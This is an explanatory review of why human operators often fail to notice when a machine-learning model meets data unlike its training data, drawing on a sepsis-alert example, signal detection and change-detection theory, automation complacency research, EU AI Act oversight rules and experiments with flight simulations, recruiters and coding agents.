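# Recognising out-of-distribution situations in real time: why operators miss the moment a model's training stops applying

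## When a model's training stops applying, and who is meant to notice

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a patient's vital signs or a camera image, into an output, such as a risk score or the position of a runway. Its developers fit it to past examples, the training data, and test it on further examples from the same source. The accuracy they measure holds only while the model receives cases of that kind. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Partly because such shifts often produce no visible fault, many organisations appoint an operator, a person who supervises the system in use and can override its output or take over from it. Research on how well this arrangement works comes from machine learning, the psychology of automation, clinical medicine and accident investigation.

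### A sepsis score and a new disease

A hospital might use a model trained on several years of ordinary admissions to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model combines temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results into a score between 0 and 100, which appears beside the patient's name. When the score exceeds a set threshold, the nurse on duty receives an alert and has to decide whether to call a doctor and draw blood for cultures. Then one spring a new viral disease reaches the city, and the wards fill with feverish, fast-breathing patients, most of whom have the virus and no bacterial infection. A score of 70 for one of these patients looks the same on the screen as a 70 from the previous winter.

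The example is invented but close to a real one. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to the pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

An in-distribution input resembles the training data, which here means a patient similar to the earlier admissions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, such as a child if the developers had records of adults only. The model may still be right about the child, but its test accuracy no longer indicates how often it will be right in such cases. There is no sharp border between the two kinds of input, so somebody has to choose how unfamiliar an input must be to count as OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You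 Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test photographs in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The photographs at the 80% step already differed from the training data, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly.

### Three ways for the data to change

Here, x is everything the model receives about a patient and y is the true outcome, sepsis or no sepsis. P(x) is how often each combination of signs occurs, and P(y) is how common sepsis is. P(y|x) is the probability of sepsis given the signs, which the model estimates. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) formally defines a distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution P(x, y) in one data set and in another. Researchers classify shifts by which of P(x), P(y) and P(y|x)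 has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a hospital cancels planned operations. The remaining patients are sicker on average, but patients with a given set of signs have the same risk as before. The model can still do worse, because many of the patients it now scores are of a kind that was rare in its training data.

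In prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the way the condition presents, stays the same. Suppose that 80% of patients with sepsis have a fever and 10% of the others do. If sepsis affects 10% of patients, Bayes' theorem gives a feverish patient a probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If sepsis falls to 2% of patients, the same fever implies 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. A model that learned the old figure now overstates the risk more than threefold, although sepsis itself looks as it always did. (Groh's printed formula for this case holds P(y|x) constant instead, which is apparently a slip: if P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can move only because P(x) has moved, and that is covariate shift again.)

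Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. For example, fever with fast breathing used to point to bacteria and now points mostly to a virus. Perhaps 30 in 100 patients with a particular chart had sepsis last year, and 10 in 100 have it now. The training data contained thousands of charts like it, so nothing about the chart is new.

Concept shift can leave every input looking normal. Any check that works on inputs alone computes some function of x, and if P(x) has not changed, the results of that function have the same distribution after the shift as before it. A nurse who sees only the score can't detect the shift either, because the score is also a function of x. Outcomes could reveal the change, and so could knowledge from outside the data, such as the news that a new disease is in the city.

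Groh observes that most real shifts change the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them at once, so a real pandemic would leave some trace in the charts. But the size of that trace measures how far the distribution of inputs, P(x), has moved, which need not correspond to how wrong the scores have become.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, or worth overriding

The nurse faces three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the patient is unlike the training data, whether the score is wrong, and whether to act against it.

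Guérin and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar inputs from errors by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer, f(x), equals the correct one, Ω(x). The scope only partly overlaps with the in-distribution inputs. A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input therefore discards correct answers where the model generalises beyond its training distribution, and it misses the model's errors on familiar inputs.

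To see how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it with image classifiers of two network designs on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the classifier had no label for, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct answers in those tests. The 7% depends on the mix of images. With fewer unfamiliar ones, the detector would have missed a larger share of the errors, because more of them would have been on familiar images. A hospital ward in an ordinary month is likely to have few unfamiliar patients.

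In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on cameras that locate the runway during landing, add a third check to these two, which is whether the system is inside its operational design domain (the conditions its designers intended it for). This may be the easiest check of all on the ward, because staff can know that an epidemic has begun without examining a chart. But it only helps if someone has written down which conditions the model was meant for, and Dario and colleagues point out that the limits stated for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data.

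Whether to intervene is a separate question, because it depends on what is at stake and what the operator would do instead. The model put the feverish patient's risk at 47% when it was really 14%. If the hospital investigates everyone above 10%, the nurse should still draw the blood even though the score is badly wrong. An override is worthwhile only when the operator's alternative has a better expected outcome than the system's recommendation, given everything the operator knows. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

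It helps to distinguish four outcomes. The nurse catches a shift when they realise that the score no longer means what it did, examine the patient and ask for a test that distinguishes the virus from bacteria. They miss it when they go on acting on the scores as before. They override the model needlessly when they reject a score that was right, either because nothing had changed or because the model coped with an unfamiliar patient. Finally, they may correctly suspect that the alerts have become unreliable but respond wrongly by ignoring all of them, including the one for a patient who does have bacterial sepsis. A researcher can't tell these outcomes apart by counting overrides alone, and also has to know whether the data had shifted, what the model should have answered and what the operator did next.

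### What "in real time" adds

A researcher reviewing the case has the laboratory results, but the nurse has to act before they arrive, because cultures commonly take a day or more and treatment for sepsis cannot wait that long. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) make the general point that when nobody can inspect a model's workings, users can judge a prediction only by the final outcome. But if the nurse acts on the alert and the patient recovers after antibiotics, the recovery does not show whether the patient needed them.

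A single error doesn't reveal much either. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes how an ordinary, gradual shift affected a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it would have in its original period. That is one extra mistake in about twelve patients, mixed in with the mistakes the model had always made, so a nurse would need a long memory and a good record of outcomes to notice the change.

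The same change is easier to see across many patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in early 2020, though they did not check whether the alerts were correct. Finlayson and colleagues ask frontline clinicians to report predictions that conflict with their own judgement and any change in their patients or practice, and they ask a governance committee to track accuracy and the make-up of the patient population. The committee can protect next month's patients, but only the nurse and the doctor on call are in a position to question a score of 70 for a patient tonight.

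Software can take over part of the task. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and gives them no score. The nurse in the example has no such label. A wrong score on that screen is a silent failure, an error that produces no alarm, crash or visibly odd output.

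### How attention and trust go wrong

Psychologists have names for two habits that make silent failures hard to catch. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, so that people miss its failures or catch them late. A complacent nurse, for example, does not look at the chart. According to Challen and colleagues, people using imperfect decision aids are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. Automation bias, which often occurs together with complacency, is following an automated recommendation instead of weighing the other evidence, as when a nurse has the chart open but still goes by the score.

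Both habits become more dangerous when a distribution shift occurs. Challen and colleagues illustrate this with a clinician who uses a normally dependable model to assess possible cancers. The model confidently predicts low risk for an unfamiliar case, and the busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Their example is a hypothetical about how known weaknesses might combine, but Finlayson and colleagues cite one documented case of over-reliance, in which radiologists became worse at finding disease on mammograms when they relied on a computer aid.

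Algorithm aversion, the opposite error to complacency, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, typically after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Measures meant to reduce complacency can cause it. If the hospital warns its nurses often enough that the score may be wrong, some will stop using it on patients for whom it works.

To avoid both errors, the operator needs what human-factors research calls situation awareness, which has three levels. The nurse has to perceive what is happening (many more alerts, many feverish patients), understand it (a virus now causes most of the fevers, so the score overstates the risk of bacterial sepsis) and project what comes next (the alerts will stay unreliable while the epidemic lasts, and a real case will be harder to pick out). An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. For example, nurses who complain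 of too many alerts have perceived the change but may not understand it.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The question matters in practice because legislators have begun to write human oversight into safety law, most clearly in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, as consolidated at 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. Providers must supply a system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, which the text mentions by name.

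Article 14 requires the company that provides the system to enable the nurse overseeing it to notice problems, "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not require the nurse to actually notice them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects causes of automation bias in design and in the context of use, and it finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. The hospital controls much of that context, including staffing, workload and the length of a shift.

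None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the requirements from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It gives late technical standards as one reason for these dates. A sepsis model sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design then changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using a model trained on outdated patient data for years without Article 14 applying to it.

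Inspectors will also have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a stop button works. To find out whether nurses would recognise a reason to press it, the inspector would have to show them ordinary-looking charts with wrong scores and count how many of those scores they question.

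## What theory predicts about noticing a rare change

To judge how often a nurse questions a model's wrong scores, an inspector needs to know how often a good nurse would. The inspector can compare the nurse with an ideal observer, whose performance on the same evidence can be calculated from theory. Even an ideal observer misses many rare failures and needs dozens of cases to notice that a model has become worse.

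### Judging one case at a time

Signal detection theory describes an observer who has to pick out rare events from ambiguous evidence. Douer and Meyer (2019) set out its standard form in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* and apply it to people who work with automated classifiers. In the hospital example, the rare event is a failure, meaning a badly wrong score. The evidence is how suspicious the score looks to the nurse, given everything they can see. The theory treats this suspicion as a single number. The number follows a bell curve among correct scores, and one of the same width but with a higher average among wrong scores. The curves overlap, so some correct scores look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine.

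Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the observer can't tell wrong scores from correct ones. If d′ is 2, the average wrong score looks more suspicious than about 98% of correct ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the observer acts, here by questioning the score. A lower criterion catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, in which the nurse questions a correct score.

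The best criterion depends on how common failures are and what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer give a formula in terms of payoffs, which simplifies to

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate, the share of cases that are failures. The observer should question a score only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong score as from a correct one.

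Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a failure, d′ is 2, and the observer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. Then β is 999. In a million cases, the observer would catch about 7 of the 1,000 failures (0.7%) and raise about 4 false alarms, for a total of 997 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for an observer who never raised an alarm.

On a ward, missing a failure usually does far more harm than checking a chart unnecessarily. The table shows the best an observer can do as misses become more harmful, with the same base rate and sensitivity.

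| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Failures caught | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.004 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 44% | 16 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 159 | 0.5% |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a nurse who makes the best possible use of the evidence still misses more than half of the failures, and only about one in 37 of their alarms is real. To catch 90% of failures, they would have to question almost a quarter of all correct scores. Training or effort can't improve on these figures unless it raises d′, for example by giving the nurse better evidence.

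Douer and Meyer note that their calculation assumes perfect rationality and perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A distribution shift undermines the second assumption because it can change p without warning. If failures rise from 1 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000, the best criterion falls so far that an observer using it would catch 97% of them, but would also question 43% of correct scores. A nurse who doesn't know about the rise keeps the old criterion and still catches 44%. About 60% of the nurse's alarms are now real, compared with 3% before, but the nurse can use this clue only after learning how the alarms turned out.

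The same problem affects how readily people accept advice in general. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a neutral attitude works best. When the AI is more accurate, a tendency to accept its advice improves the result, but if a shift makes the AI less accurate than the person, the same tendency makes the result worse.

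Software that flags suspicious cases also changes the calculation. Suppose a detector flags 80% of failures and 5% of correct scores, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurse's. According to the rule in Douer and Meyer, the nurse should use a lower criterion for flagged scores and a higher one for the rest. If a miss is still treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the nurse then catches about 75% of all failures instead of 44%, with slightly fewer false alarms, but only 18% of the failures that the detector misses. In this model, that is the best use of the evidence, though an outsider might call it carelessness about unflagged scores.

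### Noticing that the error rate has risen

A nurse who judges each case separately can miss a change that shows only across many small surprises. Statisticians call spotting such a change as it happens "sequential change detection". *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with simulated measurements whose average rises from 0 to 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is invisible on a graph, but in the run shown, a running tally crosses the alarm threshold 60 measurements after the change. A threshold half as high would have caused a false alarm long before the change.

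The tally is the CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. After each case, the observer compares how probable the outcome would be after the change, f₁, with how probable it was before, f₀, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to the tally W:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln(f₁ / f₀))

The tally never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. When the tally reaches a set threshold, the observer declares a change.

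Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 20%. Each error adds ln(0.20 / 0.05), or 1.39, and each correct output subtracts 0.17, so one error outweighs eight correct outputs. Before the change, the tally tends to drift down towards zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of 0.14 per case. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions, a measure of how easily data from the new one can be told from data from the old. The average delay is then approximately

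delay ≈ ln(mean number of cases between false alarms) / KL divergence

If the observer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 cases, the detection delay is 9.21 / 0.14, or about 66 cases. About 13 of those cases would be errors, compared with about three at the old rate.

A cleverer rule would not shorten the delay much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) still gives the same ratio as the lower limit on the delay for any method. Tolerating more false alarms doesn't help much either, because the delay varies with the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 100 cases, the delay is still 33 cases. The size of the change matters far more. If the error rate rises from 5%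 to only 10%, the delay is about 446 cases.

These figures assume an observer who learns every outcome immediately, which no nurse does. If a ward scores 20 patients a day, 66 cases take a little over three days. If each outcome takes two days to arrive, the ward will have scored another 40 patients by the time of the alarm, or 106 in total. If staff learn the outcome for only one patient in four, chosen at random, and keep the same threshold, they need 264 patients to collect 66 outcomes. With the two-day wait, the alarm comes after about 304 patients and 15 days, during which the model makes about 60 errors.

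Hospitals rarely learn outcomes for a random sample of patients, though, and a biased sample can be worse than a small one. If a ward takes cultures only from patients whose score triggered an alert, staff learn which alerts were false but not which patients the model missed. If the shift only adds missed patients, the outcomes staff see have the same distribution as before. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then zero, so even an ideal observer cannot detect the change.

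The calculation also assumes that the observer knows both error rates. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) derives the corresponding limit when the observer knows only a range of possibilities. This limit replaces the ordinary KL divergence with the divergence between the new distribution and the possible old distribution most similar to it. If staff know only that the old error rate was between 5% and 10%, they have to guard against the possibility that it was 10%. A rise to 20% then takes about 207 cases to detect instead of 66. Many hospitals may not know a model's local error rate even that precisely.

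Finally, the simple version of the theory assumes that cases are independent and that the change is abrupt. But patients in an epidemic share a cause, so errors can come in clusters, and a cluster may look like a lasting change. A model that declines over years, such as the intensive-care sepsis model described earlier, has no single moment of change to find. Xie and colleagues describe extensions for dependent and changing data, but the figure of 66 cases comes from the simple version.

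### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer looks at every case. Real operators have other work and must decide how often to look, so they can miss a failure while rightly attending to something else. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes their objection that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator checked less often than was optimal.

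A simple inspection model shows how long an optimal operator can overlook a failure. Suppose a check costs one minute of a nurse's time, failures begin on average once in 1,000 hours, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing 20 minutes of the nurse's time. Frequent checks waste time and infrequent ones let failures run on. The total cost is lowest when the interval between checks is

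√(2 × cost of a check / (failure rate × harm per hour)) = √(2 × 1 / (0.001 × 20)) = 10 hours

A nurse who follows this schedule perfectly will take five hours on average to notice a failure, and sometimes nearly ten. An investigator who knows only that a failure went unnoticed for nine hours can't tell whether the nurse was following the schedule or had stopped checking.

Besides the miss itself, investigators can record how often people check, using eye movements or the times at which a nurse opens a chart, and compare the result with a norm. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this approach to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated. It uses a model to measure how inefficiently participants divided their attention. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation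 monitored inefficiently, which could be a sign of complacency. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

This makes complacency testable, but the result depends on which model sets the standard. In the inspection model above, the best interval between checks doubles when failures become four times rarer, so an operator should check reliable automation less. In the flight-simulation model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. An operator who checks less as a system proves reliable would therefore be right under the first model but wrong under the second. Judging the operator requires first justifying the costs in the model.

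If a shift in the data makes failures a hundred times more frequent, the best interval in the inspection model falls from ten hours to one. A nurse who still checks every ten hours is now checking far less often than the risk warrants. By the usual definition, the nurse has become complacent, but it would be hard to blame them unless they had some way of knowing that the risk had risen.

People may also develop their checking habits without weighing trade-offs. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the links between them. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and periodically returning control to the operator. It provides a mechanism by which complacency could develop, but it doesn't establish whether a particular operator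 checked too little.

### Losing the practice needed for hard cases

All of these calculations treat the operator's abilities as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues, without mathematics, that automation itself weakens them. She was writing mainly about process industries such as chemical production, where automatic controllers handled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. Operators then have to do the hardest part of the job without the practice they used to get from the easier part.

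Bainbridge describes how operators who only monitor a process can lose the ability to control it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire it only by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

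Watching for failures is no easier than taking over. Bainbridge says, citing experiments on vigilance, that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Organisations also often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

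Bainbridge's argument implies, in signal detection terms, that automation can lower d′. If one case in 1,000 is a failure and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an observer using the best threshold catches 44% of failures at a d′ of 2, but only about 4% at a d′ of 1. A loss of skill of that size could therefore remove most of the protection that an organisation expects from its operator.

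Most of the remedies Bainbridge considers have drawbacks. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for unforeseen faults has to teach general strategies. The same applies to OOD inputs, since trainers can rehearse an epidemic but not every way future patients might differ from past ones. Deliberately making the computer fail more often, to keep operators alert, would teach them to distrust it. Bainbridge also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

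The argument depends on operators losing the relevant practice and not getting it elsewhere. That is plausible for someone who watches a control panel all day. The loss may be smaller for a nurse who uses a sepsis score, because she still examines patients on every shift. But a nurse trained entirely alongside the score might never learn to assess sepsis without it. Bainbridge draws on studies of process operators and pilots but doesn't measure how quickly skills fade or how many failures people miss as a result.

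### How people set the criterion, and what they can see

When costs and probabilities are known, theory gives the best criterion, but it doesn't establish which criterion people actually use. In two laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer, people classified items with the help of simple automated classifiers, and a model that assumed ideal behaviour predicted their actual contribution well. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better classifier, which they relied on less than they should have.

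The design of the system can also move the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help based on stored GPT-4 outputs, which the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence than people without help to decide that a theme was present, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. The participants were members of the public who each solved 20 puzzles, and they were looking for a theme, not a failure of the AI. The results therefore don't show how a nurse would set a criterion for questioning a score.

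Theory also can't supply the value of d′, which the examples above assumed to be 2. It depends on what the operator can see and how well they use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection, with questions about whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely and whether the person can notice them. For a silent failure, the answer to all of these may be no. If nothing the nurse can see distinguishes a wrong score from a correct one, d′ is zero. With one failure per 1,000 cases, the best policy is then to accept every score, unless a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

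## Experiments on whether people notice that automation has failed

In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure how many failures people miss when they watch automation, a question Bainbridge had left open. They used flight simulations in which the automation sometimes failed. Researchers now run similar experiments with software that writes code or browses the web.

### Missed malfunctions in a flight simulation

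Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to operate a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how well participants caught those.

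The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants this stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. The constant group included people whose routine had low reliability throughout, which suggests that people can stop closely watching even an unreliable system.

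When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. This control condition rules out the explanation that the misses happened because the failures were too hard to see. In signal detection terms, d′ was high when people looked at the display, but the second and third tasks stopped them from looking enough.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research that followed and describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This shift may be rational, as the earlier discussion of optimal monitoring suggested, because hand-flying gets worse as soon as the operator neglects it, while neglecting reliable automation usually does no harm. The paper also cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation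 was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But moving the display does not seem to solve the problem, because complacency persisted when two groups of researchers put the monitoring task in the centre of the screen. Merritt and colleagues conclude that people can have a display in view without paying attention to it. A hospital that logs how often nurses open a patient's chart would therefore count a nurse as having checked the chart even if she looked at it without paying attention.

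### The first failure, and whether skill helps

People who have seen a system work without error tend to handle its first failure worse than later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. Ordinary learning from experience could explain part of it. Suppose an operator starts with no idea of the error rate and sees 200 correct outputs. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance that the next output is wrong at 1 in 202, or 0.5%. One failure doubles the estimate to 1.0%, and a second raises it by only half, to 1.5%. The first failure changes the operator's expectations most, but that change comes too late to help the operator catch it.

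Silent failures make this worse, because an operator who misses one counts it as a success and lowers their estimate of the error rate slightly when they should raise it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Merritt and colleagues also report complacency in both groups. They looked instead for differences in attitude, using an online questionnaire that 475 people answered. Attitudes to monitoring correlated moderately (0.42 in size) with how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations. This accounts for about 18% of the variation in their answers, and their actual checking may differ.

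Later experiments with AI give a more detailed picture of expertise, because they distinguish skill at the underlying task from familiarity with the tool.

### When a better AI makes people work less

If people check less as a system improves, a better system could lead to worse decisions overall. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model of how this could happen and tests it on recruiters.

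In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. An AI provides a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for poor ones. A number a describes how precise the AI is: at a = 1 the score is worthless, and it becomes more informative as a rises. If p is the share of candidates who are good, Bayes' theorem gives

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / (p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1))

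The recruiter can also examine the candidate personally, which always gives the right answer but takes effort C, measured relative to the value of a correct decision. The recruiter does so only when the AI leaves enough doubt, meaning that the probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI produces fewer doubtful cases, so the recruiter checks less often and misses more of the AI's confident mistakes.

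The table gives an example where half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. In the last column, a distribution shift makes the AI's scores worthless. But they look as confident as random numbers between 0 and 1 would, and the recruiter trusts them as much as before.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions after an unnoticed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
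| 50% (guessing) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 40% |

Replacing the 75% AI with the 85% AI leads to more wrong decisions, but a nearly perfect AI leads to fewer again. Dell'Acqua calls this relationship U-shaped. Counting the effort saved, the recruiter still benefits from each improvement. As in the earlier inspection model, checking less becomes a problem only after the shift, which here does the most damage where the AI had performed best.

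Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so there was a right answer for each candidate. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the recruiters worked with an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or with no AI, and they knew which kind they had. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with lower-quality AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically and judged the candidates more accurately. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was higher-quality.

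The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) calculates from the experiment's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The two AI groups' accuracy differed significantly only on a measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and that difference was barely significant.

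These figures also fit poorly with the image of a recruiter asleep at the wheel. Someone who copied every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time. To score 74%, the recruiters must have departed from its advice in at least 11% of cases, and most of those departures must have been mistakes. If Collins has read the regressions correctly, overriding correct advice reduced that group's accuracy more than blindly accepting wrong advice did.

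Collins adds that the recruiters were told one system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have changed how hard people worked, regardless of the accuracy figures. This matters outside the laboratory too, because an operator often knows a system's reliability mainly from its supplier's description, which may stay the same after the system gets worse.

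### Code that passes its tests

In the flight simulation, people could see a failure if they looked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied failures that people can find only by checking in the right way. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which is software that writes and edits programs on instruction. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before handing it over. In the remaining two, the code failed the tests, and a comment beside the result pointed out the problem.

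One task was to add up a gym member's charges, subtracting any refunds. The defective code ignored refunds, so it would return 50 instead of zero for a member who paid 50 and got 50 back. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A participant had to think of testing a refund or find the fault by reading the code.

People readily identified the faults that the tests exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). One participant recorded no activity in the last silent-defect task. Difficulty varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund fault, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into a single booking.

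Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the fault. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed over a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the study, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each participant's messages, tests and edits to find where the checking went wrong. The misses were not simply due to a failure to check.

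| What happened in the 43 missed cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| The participant made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect and did not fix it | 4 |

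In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never saw anything that could have revealed the fault, and more checks of the same kind would not have helped. In the earlier calculations, d′ was a property of the evidence in front of the observer, but these participants partly determined their own d′ by choosing what to test.

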